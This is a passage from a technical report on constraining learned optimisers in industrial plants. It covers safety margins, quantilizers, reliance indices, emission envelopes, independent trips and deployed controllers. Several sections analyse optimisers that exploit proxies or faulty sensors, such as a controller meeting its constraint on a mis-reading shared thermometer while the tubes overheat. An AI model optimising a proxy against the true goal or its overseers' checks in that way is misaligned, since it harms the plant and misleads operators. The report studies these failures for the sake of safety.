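If the engineers instead set S to the steepest slope in the records, they will use 0.5. The first step then takes the boiler to 2.02% oxygen, where the loss of 1.14 seems acceptable. From there, the rule permits a move of up to 1.72 points, which could take oxygen to 0.5%, where the loss is 5.98. Each step follows correctly from S, but S came from a region where the loss curve was nearly straight.

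A Gaussian process makes a similar assumption about how quickly the quantity can change, and software normally estimates that from the data too. Petsagkourakis and colleagues show the danger by fitting one to very precise measurements of x sin x. Its estimated uncertainty between and beyond the data points was so small that the true function lay outside even a band of ten standard deviations. A band that wide should contain the true value about 99% of the time, whatever the distribution.

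Their remedy is to combine the margin with a trust region, which limits the size of each step. They tested this on the simulated bioreactor that makes pigment from algae, requiring each limit to hold with 90% probability, which gives r = 3. The combined scheme crossed limits less often than any of the three alternatives.

With the trust region but no margin, the scheme crossed limits more often and was slower, because it had to retreat after each crossing. With the margin but no trust region, the results improved very quickly, but the scheme broke the nitrate limit by a large amount. Part of that improvement may have come from the violations, since settings beyond a limit can produce more pigment. A version with both protections but no physical model of the algae broke fewer limits than those two and took much longer to improve. All of these tests were in simulation, and even the best version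 occasionally crossed a limit.

### Harms nobody listed

A limit on tube temperature protects a furnace from overheating, but an optimiser can stay within that limit and still heat and cool the tubes several times a day to follow the price of gas. If repeated heating and cooling also cracks the tubes, they are unprotected unless someone thought to limit that too.

Staying inside the covered region helps somewhat, because the plant has at least survived those conditions. But the hull and the classifier limit which conditions the plant runs in, not how long it stays there. Suppose a furnace has spent 1% of its recorded time at its highest temperature. An optimiser confined to recorded conditions may run it there all the time, which multiplies any damage done at that temperature by 100.

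A quantilizer also limits the frequency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced this proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those the operators have taken in the past. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. If operators choose action a with probability p(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability p(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and never otherwise. Let h(a) be any harm that is zero or more, measured or not. The quantilizer's expected harm is then

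Σ [p(a)/q] h(a) over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) h(a) over all ordinary actions

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary operation, and the furnace could spend at most 10% of its time at its highest temperature. These limits hold even if nobody knows that the high temperature is harmful, or even that temperature matters.

This bound does not guarantee that the plant improves. Laidlaw and colleagues' result guarantees an improvement in the true reward if the proxy gain is large enough relative to the distance moved from ordinary behaviour. For a single choice, that distance, χ², is 1/q − 1. The table assumes that the proxy scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward.

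| Actions kept | Largest possible increase in expected harm | Guaranteed true gain (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top half | 2 times | 0.40 |
| Top fifth | 5 times | 0.59 |
| Top tenth | 10 times | 0.50 |
| Top twentieth | 20 times | 0.18 |
| Top hundredth | 100 times | None |

The actual gain may well be larger, but past about the top fifth, the guarantee gets worse on both counts.

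The bound is useful only if the ordinary actions are already very safe. If one in 1,000 of them destroys the furnace, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so once in 100 actions, which no operator would accept.

A quantilizer can also fail when it makes repeated choices. Suppose the tubes crack only after three hot shifts in a row, and operators run one shift in ten hot, at random. The chance that three given shifts in a row are all hot is then 1 in 1,000. If the hot shifts have the best proxy scores, a quantilizer that picks each shift separately from the top tenth will run all of them hot, and the tubes will crack. To keep the risk within ten times the operators' risk, it would have to choose among whole three-shift plans.

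A quantilizer also cannot find anything new. If the boiler's operators have used every oxygen level between 3% and 6% equally often, the tenth with the lowest predicted loss runs from 3% to 3.3%. The true loss averages 1.58 in that range, slightly higher than with a bound at 3%.

### How chip factories decide when to ignore an estimate

Semiconductor plants have had to turn these ideas into working rules. Measuring a wafer takes time and expensive equipment, so a plant may measure only one in a cassette of 25. Virtual metrology predicts the other wafers' measurements from temperature, pressure and other readings from the machine that processed them. A controller can use these predictions to adjust the machine after every wafer. Kao, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* that using an unreliable prediction may be worse than using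 none.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, proposed a reliance index between 0 and 1, with a threshold below which someone should examine the prediction further. A related patent, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, explains the calculation. Two different kinds of model, such as a neural network and a linear regression, predict the same wafer. The software draws a bell curve of standard deviation 1 around each standardised prediction, and the index is the area where the curves overlap. If the predictions differ by d standard deviations, this equals

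2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The index is 1 when the models agree exactly, 0.62 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.32 when they are two apart. The patent sets the threshold from the largest error the plant will tolerate. In its worked example, a tolerance of 3% gives a threshold of 0.567, so the models may differ by about 1.14 standard deviations.

Using two kinds of model is better than using 100 straight lines, but they learn from the same wafers and can still be wrong together. The patent therefore adds a similarity index, which measures how far a wafer's readings z are from the historical average:

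D² = zᵀR⁻¹z

Here z holds the readings in standard deviations from their averages, and R holds the correlations between them. Including R lets the index detect unusual combinations of readings. Suppose two readings have a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. If both are two standard deviations high, D² is 4.2. If one is two standard deviations high and the other is two low, D² is 80, although each is still only two standard deviations from its average. By default, the threshold is two to three times the largest value of the index in the training data.

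The two indices together control a coloured light:

| | Readings familiar | Readings unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models agree | Green: trust the prediction | Blue: check the readings |
| Models disagree | Yellow: prediction may be wrong | Red: don't trust it |

In the patent's example, engineers trained the models on 100 wafers with 24 readings each, then used them to make predictions for the last 24 wafers of a cassette. The light was red for wafers 107 and 120 and blue for wafer 114, where the models agreed but the readings were unfamiliar. An ensemble alone would have passed wafer 114, but nobody measured that wafer, so the example doesn't show that its prediction was wrong.

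Like the convex hull, the similarity index can accept points that lie in gaps in the historical data, and it can even give them the best score. The index is lowest at the average of the data. If a machine has run in two equally common regimes, the point halfway between them scores zero, the best possible value, even if the machine has never run there.

National Cheng Kung University's *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, a later patent, connects the indices to the controller. After each wafer, the controller updates its estimate of how far the machine has drifted:

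new estimate = α × (latest deviation) + (1 − α) × (old estimate)

If the reliance index is too low or the similarity index too high, α becomes zero, so that wafer doesn't change the controller's estimate. Otherwise, α depends on the reliance index.

The patent tests this in five simulated runs of a machine that polishes 600 wafers between services. The controller that treated every prediction as a real measurement performed worst, and the best version that used predictions came close to a controller with a real measurement of every wafer. These results support the general idea. On average, however, the controller did better when α was proportional to 1 minus the reliance index than when it was proportional to the index itself, which means it did better when it reacted less to the predictions rated more reliable. The patent attributes this to a stable process needing only small corrections.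 Some of the benefit may therefore have come from smaller corrections in general, not from ignoring bad predictions.

### A legal limit on where an estimate counts

US regulators face a similar problem with air pollution. A plant can measure nitrogen oxides with an analyser in its chimney or, with approval, use software called a predictive emission monitoring system to estimate them from process readings such as fuel flow and temperature. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for these systems took effect on 24 April 2009 (EPA, 2009).

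EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) requires the plant to define an operating envelope, a minimum and maximum for each input, before certification. Data from outside the envelope can't be used to show that the plant meets its emission limit. The system must also alert the operator when an input leaves its range. If the plant can't support its envelope with data from the system's development, the envelope shrinks to the range covered in the certification test.

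The rule even classes a sensor that works perfectly as "defective" if its reading lies outside the envelope. The word is odd, but the classification is sound, because an estimate based on that reading is unproven even if the reading is correct.

To widen the envelope, a plant must repeat the system's certification tests in the new range. EPA gives the example of a system developed for 80–100% of a unit's range that the owner wants to use at 50–100%. If the system monitors compliance continually, the tests require at least 27 comparisons with a reference method, nine each at low, medium and high load. At concentrations above 100 parts per million, the system's relative accuracy, a measure of error that includes an allowance for uncertainty, must be 10% or lower at each load.

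After that, the system must test its sensors daily. In the first year, the owner also compares it with a portable analyser or reference method every quarter, with a longer test once a year. These comparisons can reveal an estimate that is wrong inside its envelope. The virtual metrology example had no such comparison for wafer 114.

The envelope still limits each variable separately, so it would allow the burner with 100 units of fuel and 500 of air. An optimiser that minimised the estimated emissions could search for such combinations. The quarterly audit needs only three half-hour comparisons, so it might miss a combination that the optimiser uses only on some days. The rule requires recertification after changes that could significantly affect emissions, including new operating modes. A plant that lets an optimiser choose its setpoints would be wise to treat this as a new operating mode.

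The rule also governs only what the plant may report. A plant outside its envelope can keep running, but without valid data to show that it complies. The rule therefore gives the owner a reason to return to the envelope or certify a wider one, but it doesn't stop an optimiser from leaving the envelope.

### When the limits leave no action

Each extra constraint rules out some settings, and a cautious engineer can easily rule out all of them. Suppose the heater's outlet temperature must stay below 600°C to protect the tubes and above 585°C to make good product. With a margin of 8.2°C on each side, the predicted temperature must be at most 591.8°C and at least 593.2°C, which is impossible. A better model, with a standard deviation of 4°C, would leave a window of 1.8°C.

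The problem gets worse with more limits. If a plant has ten limits and the overall risk of breaking any of them must be at most 5%, the simplest way to guarantee this is to allow each limit a risk of 0.5%. The heater then needs a margin of 12.9°C if errors are normally distributed, and 70.5°C if they could follow any distribution.

One way out is to let the optimiser break a limit at a price:

minimise Ĵ(u) + ws, subject to T̂(u) ≤ 591.8 + s and s ≥ 0

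where s is the excess in degrees and w is the price per degree. The problem then always has a solution, at least for this limit. But the limit has become part of the objective, and if an extra degree earns more than w, the optimiser will pay for it even when a safe setting exists. The price therefore has to be well above anything a degree could earn, and the engineer has to decide which limits may give way first. Here, off-grade product is presumably better than a burst tube.

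Another way is to keep the current value. When the scheme of Petsagkourakis and colleagues finds no permitted setting, the plant keeps its current one and the next search covers a smaller zone. The chip controller likewise keeps its old estimate, and will usually get a real measurement from the next cassette.

Holding the current setting works if only the model is wrong, but it may not if the plant itself has changed. If the feed becomes dirtier than any in the records, every action lies outside the covered region, because the feed is an input to the model that the optimiser can't choose. The classifier then rejects every action, including keeping the current setting. The old fuel flow may also be wrong for the new feed, and holding it could let the tubes overheat. The plant then needs a controller that doesn't rely on the model, such as a temperature loop with its own thermometer that cuts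 the fuel as the outlet gets hotter.

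## What protects the plant when the optimiser's own constraints are wrong?

A temperature loop that cuts the fuel is still part of the ordinary control system. If it shares a thermometer with the optimiser, one bad reading can make both act wrongly. Hazardous plants therefore have further protection that does not depend on the optimiser, its model or its constraints.

### Relief valves, interlocks and trips

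A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel pushes harder than the spring. The valve needs no software or electricity, so a wrong model can't affect it. It can still stick or become plugged, and it protects only against hazards that raise the pressure.

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, it may keep a burner's fuel valve shut until the air fan is running.

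A safety instrumented system shuts equipment down, or "trips" it, when a measurement passes a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with the limits, and final elements, which are usually valves. The main standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The rules described here come from its first edition, IEC (2003). IEC (2026) lists a 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment that has since replaced it, so details may differ.

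IEC requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. If one device serves both systems, and its failure would upset the process and disable the trip, the designers must show that the overall risk is acceptable. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group called the 61508 Association, applies separation to the sensors, logic, final elements and wiring.

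The 61508 Association recommends separating control systems from safety systems partly because engineers change control systems far more often. This seems especially relevant to a learned optimiser, which its owners may retrain every few months. The association also warns that the same people may design and maintain both systems, and prefers separate teams. If engineers used the learned model's predictions to choose the trip point, separate wiring would not correct that mistake.

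### A thermometer that reads 40°C low

The numbers in this example are invented. Each extra unit of fuel raises a heater's outlet temperature by 8°C. The optimiser maximises fuel flow while keeping the predicted outlet temperature at or below 590°C. A separate trip closes its own fuel valve at 615°C, and temperatures above 625°C damage the tubes.

The heater is running at 590°C when the control thermometer starts to read 40°C low. The optimiser corrects its model with fresh measurements, so it lowers every prediction by 40°C. It then calculates that there is room for five more units of fuel, but it adds at most two units per cycle.

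| Extra fuel | True outlet | Control thermometer | Room below the optimiser's limit | Trip with its own thermometer | Trip sharing the control thermometer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 units | 590°C | 550°C | 40°C | Receives 590°C, no action | Receives 550°C, no action |
| 2 units | 606°C | 566°C | 24°C | Receives 606°C, no action | Receives 566°C, no action |
| 4 units | 622°C | 582°C | 8°C | Has closed the fuel valve at 615°C | Receives 582°C, no action |
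| 5 units | 630°C | 590°C | None | Heater already shut down | Receives 590°C, no action |

With the shared thermometer, the heater settles at 630°C while every screen shows 590°C. The optimiser has satisfied its constraint, and the trip's logic and valve work correctly. Feedback made things worse here, because an uncorrected model would not have changed the fuel flow.

Two separate thermometers can still fail together, for instance if the same deposit insulates both. IEC requires designers to assess such common causes, and asks whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug a sensor. Suppose the trip is out of action 0.5% of the time for unrelated reasons, and 5% of the faults in the control thermometer also affect the trip's thermometer. The trip then fails in about 5.5% of the control thermometer's faults, and reduces the risk from them about 18-fold instead of 200-fold.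 A different type of thermometer in a different place would help more than a second copy of the first.

The control system can also compare the two readings, since IEC allows the systems to exchange information if this doesn't compromise safety. An alarm set to a 10°C difference would sound as soon as the 40°C fault appeared, before the optimiser added any fuel.

A trip also has to act in time. If the thermometer and valve together take two minutes to respond, an outlet that heats up by 2°C a minute peaks at about 619°C. At 10°C a minute it reaches 635°C, which damages the tubes even though the trip worked as designed. An optimiser that moves the plant faster than the operators did may therefore need a limit on how fast it can change the fuel flow.

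### Calling on the trip more often

Engineers grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which specifies how reliably it must work when needed. In the IEC's table, a SIL 1 function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, so it fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, multiplies that reduction by ten. Designers may credit an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the IEC standard with a reduction factor of less than ten. The optimiser's constraints normally run in such a system, so designers can't claim a larger reduction for them, however well the model did in tests.

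How often accidents happen depends on both the SIL and the demand rate, which is the number of times a year that the process reaches the trip point. Designers estimate the demand rate in advance, and an optimiser that runs the process closer to the limit can make that estimate wrong.

Here is another invented example. A trip develops a dangerous hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault therefore stays hidden for about six months, so the trip is out of action 0.5% of the time. This is a 200-fold risk reduction, or SIL 2. An accident happens if a demand arrives after a fault and before the next test. With λ faults and D demands a year, both arriving at random, the expected number of accidents a year is

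λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−D))/D]

Suppose the heater's highest temperature each day varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5°C, following a normal distribution.

| Average daily peak | Demands on the trip | Accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.3°C below the trip point | One in 10 years | One in about 2,070 years |
| 13.9°C below | One a year | One in about 270 years |
| 9.2°C below | One a month | One in about 110 years |

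Running 3.4°C hotter makes demands on the trip ten times as frequent and accidents more than seven times as frequent. Beyond that, accidents increase more slowly, because they can't happen more often than the trip breaks. This limit applies only to faults that last until someone finds them. If the valve instead stuck at random on one demand in 200, monthly demands would cause an accident about every 17 years.

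For functions with more than one demand a year, IEC says a different table, based on dangerous failures per hour, is normally appropriate. One failure in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1 in that table. The optimiser can therefore lower the trip's rating by making demands on it more frequent, even if the trip itself is unchanged.

The standard requires owners to check the real demand rate against the one the designers assumed. Counting trips reveals a change slowly, because even if the rate rises tenfold to one a year, there is a 37% chance of a year with none. Near misses show the change sooner. In this example, the days when the peak comes within 5°C of the trip point or passes it rise from two or three a year to about 14.

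The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged reprint of ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI, covers this effect. Its example classification has a level for AI that is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, and gives the example of a technique that changes the demand rate. An optimiser can belong at this level even if its sensors and valves are entirely separate. The classification allows only models that finish learning before they go into use at this level, which would exclude an optimiser that keeps learning during operation.

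### Damage that trips nothing

Suppose the control thermometer reads only 20°C low. The optimiser adds 2.5 units of fuel, and the outlet settles at 610°C. The separate trip receives the correct temperature but does nothing, because 610°C is below its 615°C threshold. If tube life halves with every extra 10°C, tubes that should have lasted ten years last two and a half.

Lowering the trip point to 605°C would catch this fault, but it would also shut the heater down more often during ordinary variation. The alarm that compares the two thermometers is a better remedy here. Engineers could also have the control system track tube wear using the trip's thermometer, counting each hour at 610°C as four hours at 590°C. They would need to know how fast the tubes wear, and the count would not include damage from other causes.

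A safety function protects against a specific hazardous event, so someone has to list the event first. In its *Discipline guidance*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects a site's safety report to show a direct link between each safety instrumented system and its hazard. Linking each system to a specific hazard makes it possible to design and test, but leaves unlisted harms without a trip.

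Other harms are known but don't suit a trip. Corrosion may thin a pipe for years while its temperature and pressure stay within their limits, and it may take an inspection to find it. Fouling, the build-up of deposits in equipment such as heat exchangers, may show only as a slow rise in fuel per tonne, and a sudden shutdown is a costly response to such a gradual loss of efficiency. Poor quality may appear only in a laboratory sample, and in the simulated timber kiln the wood was damaged without any alarm. For these harms, a plant depends on inspections, samples and energy accounts, and on staff who will change the optimiser's limits when the results are bad.

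### What an operator can add

IEC normally requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the logic solver. In the example with the shared thermometer, pressing the button would save the tubes, but an operator who looked only at the temperature reading would have no reason to do so.

The operator needs information that the faulty thermometer doesn't supply. The fuel reading already on the screens is one clue, because the heater is burning five more units than before at the same indicated temperature. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with Australia's cyber agency and agencies from five other countries, recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Operational technology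 means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

Extra alarms help only if operators can trust them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thermometer is faulty on one day in 1,000, and that an alarm sounds on 95% of faulty days and 2% of healthy ones. The thermometer is then faulty on only about 4.5% of the days the alarm sounds. If a second alarm has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first's, the thermometer is faulty on 69% of the days both sound. A second alarm that used the same thermometer would add much less.

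An override can also do harm. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started correctly, but operators cut their flow because they misread the water level. It therefore seems sensible to make the optimiser easy for operators to switch off and a trip hard for them to bypass. The IEC requires the safety specification to cover bypasses and how staff clear them.

Time and skill also limit what operators can do. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills needed to run the plant by hand. An operator who takes over after two years without practice may do no better than the optimiser.

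### Current guidance

CISA's guidance, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also asks owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

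Such a threshold is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. If the heater's owners judged the optimiser by the shared thermometer, they would find it exactly on target at 630°C and would not switch it off.

The formal standards are still being revised to address AI. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and was planned for publication on 7 September 2026. IEC's preview lists a clarification about AI in the standard's scope among the main changes.

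ISO/IEC is also preparing a technical specification on AI and functional safety, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI. The first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. The heater needs a conventional safety function of this kind. The third part will give examples of application, and comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

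## What have learned controllers done in working plants and buildings?

Learned controllers have run chiller plants, data centres and houses, usually by choosing setpoints for ordinary loops to follow. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, list four ways to add reinforcement learning to a building's controls: tuning a PID loop, replacing the loop, working with MPC, or choosing setpoints and schedules. Choosing setpoints leaves the existing loops and their protections in place, which is probably why owners have been willing to try it.

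| Where | Reported gain | Who measured it | Compared with | Did a person approve each action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two chiller plants | 9% and 13% less energy | The developers | A tuned rule-based controller on alternate days | No |
| Google's data centres | 12%, later about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling | The developers | Performance before AI control | No |
| Coal power stations in China | 0.31 to 0.65 points more combustion efficiency at best | The developers | The start of the same test | Yes |
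| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently not |
| Evonik butene column | 6% less steam | The company's researchers | The period before operators had the model | Yes |
| A house in Indiana | 20.9% less heat-pump energy | The researchers who ran the trial | A constant thermostat setting | No |

### Two chiller plants on alternate days

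DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane put a learned controller in charge of two chiller plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In these plants, chillers move heat from the water that cools the buildings to a second water loop, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials and their difficulties in unusual detail.

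The reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use in each five-minute step. On its own, this reward would favour switching the chillers off. Only the constraints accounted for comfort. There were 59 on the actions and 24 on predicted measurements, such as the temperature of the water going to the building.

Every five minutes, the controller worked as follows.

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 actions, such as chiller temperatures and the number of pumps running, that met all the constraints on actions.
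2. Ten neural networks predicted the average power for each combination over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement would reach.
3. The controller discarded any combination whose prediction came within one standard deviation of a limit. The standard deviation was the spread of the ten networks' predictions.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy plus one standard deviation. In 5% of steps it subtracted the standard deviation instead and picked at random, favouring combinations that looked promising but uncertain.
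5. The building's own control system checked the chosen actions and could change them before passing them to the equipment.

A margin of one standard deviation is thin. If the networks' spread measured their error exactly and the errors were normally distributed, a combination at the edge of the margin would cross the limit 16% of the time. Searching 100,000 combinations also tends to select those whose risk the networks underestimate. Luo and colleagues say the plants could tolerate a small amount of violation, and anything beyond that returned control to Trane's rules.

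The team wrote rules, separate from the networks, to decide how many chillers to run. To prevent frequent cycling, chillers may switch on or off at most once every two hours, and a model that predicts 15 minutes ahead can't plan for that. The savings therefore came from both learned control and engineers' rules.

Each trial lasted three months, and the learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor conditions and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the saving over a typical chiller plant might be larger.

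Alternating days gave both controllers similar weather, which a before-and-after comparison can't guarantee. A small bias may remain, because a building stores heat. If the learned controller left the building slightly warmer at the end of its day, the rule-based controller would have to remove that heat the next day, and in a heavy building this could take longer than the two discarded hours.

The learned controller kept most measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did. Both crossed some limits that the team had set too tightly. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had capacity to spare. They also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes or autumn weather could explain the growth.

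It also matters which equipment the reward counts. One of the controller's methods was to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. The reward counted the energy used by both, so it measured the net effect. Sending warmer water into the building also saves chiller energy, but fans elsewhere may then have to move more air, and the reward didn't count their electricity. The limit on water temperature restricts how much work can shift to the fans, but it doesn't measure the extra electricity they use.

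### A model that ignored its own actions

Before the trials, the team had less than a year of records from Trane's rules. The rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings never changed. The first networks predicted energy use accurately from the weather, the load and other readings, but their predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all, so they were useless for choosing between actions.

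The team found the fault with response tests, which change one action in the model and check the predicted effect. In one test engineers moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up or down from 42°F, and in another they cut the number of running chillers from two to one. Judging by the plant's records, two chillers use more power than one at a cooling load of around 200 tons, but less at 800 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed).

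The team eventually had a few dozen expected relationships of this kind. It averaged the errors into one score, which became the main test for deploying a new model. To improve the score, engineers cut the model's measurements from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions its own inputs. The team accepted that ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse, the same conflict as in the reflux example.

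These tests have a weakness, because some of the expected responses came from the same misleading records used to train the networks. Engineers compared hours with similar conditions to reduce the problem, but a cause they hadn't considered could still distort the model and its test in the same way.

Even after these changes, the model did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power. The team then discarded the records collected under Trane's rules, about ten times as much data as it kept, and trained only on data from days when the learned controller was in charge. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the old rules tied actions so closely to conditions that no model could separate the effects of the two.

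The new data were more varied but accumulated slowly. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so exploring in 5% of them gives about 14 deliberate experiments a day. The trials were too short to compare models with and without each fix, so nobody knows how much this choice contributed to the savings.

### Two thermometers that disagreed

Each chiller has a thermometer on its outgoing water, and another thermometer measures the water in the common pipe that serves the building. When only one chiller is running, the two readings should be nearly equal. The readings drifted apart over time, then jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

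At one point the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the common pipe. The controller had to keep the common pipe's reading at or below 45°F, and it learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought that reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the controller's improvements because the controller had corrected for a sensor that had lost its calibration.

Whether it was an improvement depends on which thermometer was right.

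| Accurate thermometer | True water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True water temperature at a 47°F setpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common pipe | 43°F | 45°F |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F |

If the common pipe's thermometer was accurate, the controller stopped cooling the water more than necessary. If the chiller's was accurate, the water ran 2°F above its limit while the constraint appeared satisfied. The chiller sensors were later recalibrated, which makes the first explanation more likely. But the controller would have acted the same way in both cases, because the networks had learned to predict the reading in the common pipe, not the true temperature.

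### Constraints that contradicted each other

The buildings' managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, and at times no combination of actions satisfied them all. The plant then went back to Trane's rules until someone flipped a switch to resume AI control. Returning to the rules is a better fallback than holding the last setpoint, because the rules keep responding to the weather and the load.

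The team traced the conflicts and relaxed the constraints involved. It also compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the rules, and found that the rules had sometimes produced actions that the constraints forbade for the learned controller. Relaxing those constraints seems fairly safe, because the plant had already run that way. Relaxing a constraint just because the optimiser predicted a saving beyond it would be harder to justify.

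### Google's data centres

The chiller controller grew out of one that cools Google's own data centres. In 2016 a Google model recommended settings for operators to apply. The operators found this too much work, so a later version applied the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts energy use and sends its chosen actions to the site.

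The control system has eight safety mechanisms. The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. The remote system and the local one each check an action against their own limits. Software monitors the plant for violations, and the remote system stays in constant communication with the site. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. The old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

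Several of these mechanisms act only after something crosses a limit, so they depend on someone choosing the right limits. Google also deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

The reported improvement in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling was 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao credit the increase to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. The baseline was each site's performance before AI control, so changes in equipment, load or weather may also have contributed.

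Like power usage effectiveness, power per ton of cooling can improve while total power rises. For example, a hypothetical plant that supplies 1,000 tons at 0.60 kW per ton uses 600 kW. If it supplied 1,100 tons at 0.56 kW per ton, the ratio would improve by 7%, but total power would rise to 616 kW. This is probably a minor problem in a data centre, where the servers produce nearly all the heat and the controller can do little to change how much they produce.

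The 30% also applies only to cooling. In the invented data centre described earlier, where cooling used 300 of 1,300 kW, a 30% cut in cooling power would reduce total power by about 7%.

### Coal plants and a simulator nobody fully trusted

A coal-fired boiler is a harder case because a bad experiment could do serious damage. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller entirely offline on one to two years of a power station's records, and installed versions of it at four stations in China. The records covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, such as the valves that feed air to the burners.

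The team first trained a neural network to simulate the coal mills, the furnace and the steam circuit. The controller then learned from a mixture of real records and simulated steps. Its reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and cutting nitrogen oxides at 0.2. The limits on load, pressure and temperature were treated as penalties, and training kept their weighted total below a threshold. Such a total can stay below the threshold even when one limit is broken, if the others hold.

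Two filters restricted the use of the simulator. The first added small random changes to the simulator's inputs. If the predictions varied widely, training discarded that simulated step. The second used another network to estimate how common each combination of state and action was in the records. If the combination was rare, training divided the reward by

1 + κ(l − p)

where p is the combination's score for how common it is, l is the threshold for counting as familiar, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5 and a score 0.2 below the threshold, the reward halves.

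Zhan and colleagues did not ban unfamiliar conditions outright, because a model can predict well outside its data if the pattern is easy to learn. The invented boiler shows the risk. A straight line fitted between 3% and 6% oxygen is equally sensitive to small input changes at 0.5% and 3%, so the first filter would not flag 0.5%. The second filter would penalise it because the records contain nothing below 3%, but whether the penalty would be large enough depends on κ.

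In the field tests, which lasted about one to two hours, the controller displayed recommended settings and human operators applied them. The largest rises in combustion efficiency above its starting value were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points in three tests at the Nanning station, and 0.56, 0.65 and 0.51 points in three at Langfang. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a rise of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

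The comparison is weak because it uses the best value during a test and the value at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency readings vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the controller has no effect. The highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average. Readings from a boiler are not independent from minute to minute, but even ten independent readings would give an apparent gain of about 0.31 points.

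Other measurements suggest that at least part of the gain was real. In one Langfang test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat went up the chimney. In another, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. At Nanning, the oxygen in the flue gas and the carbon in the ash both fell. In the invented boiler, cutting the oxygen too far leaves more fuel unburned, and the falling carbon suggests the Nanning boiler had not reached that point.

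A test of an hour or two can't show effects that take far longer to appear, such as the corrosion of furnace walls that burning coal with less air can cause.

### Recent deployments in gas and chemicals

Several learned controllers from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa now help run the unit that removes acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*. Units like this usually wash the gas with an amine solution that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then strip them out with steam so the plant can reuse the solution.

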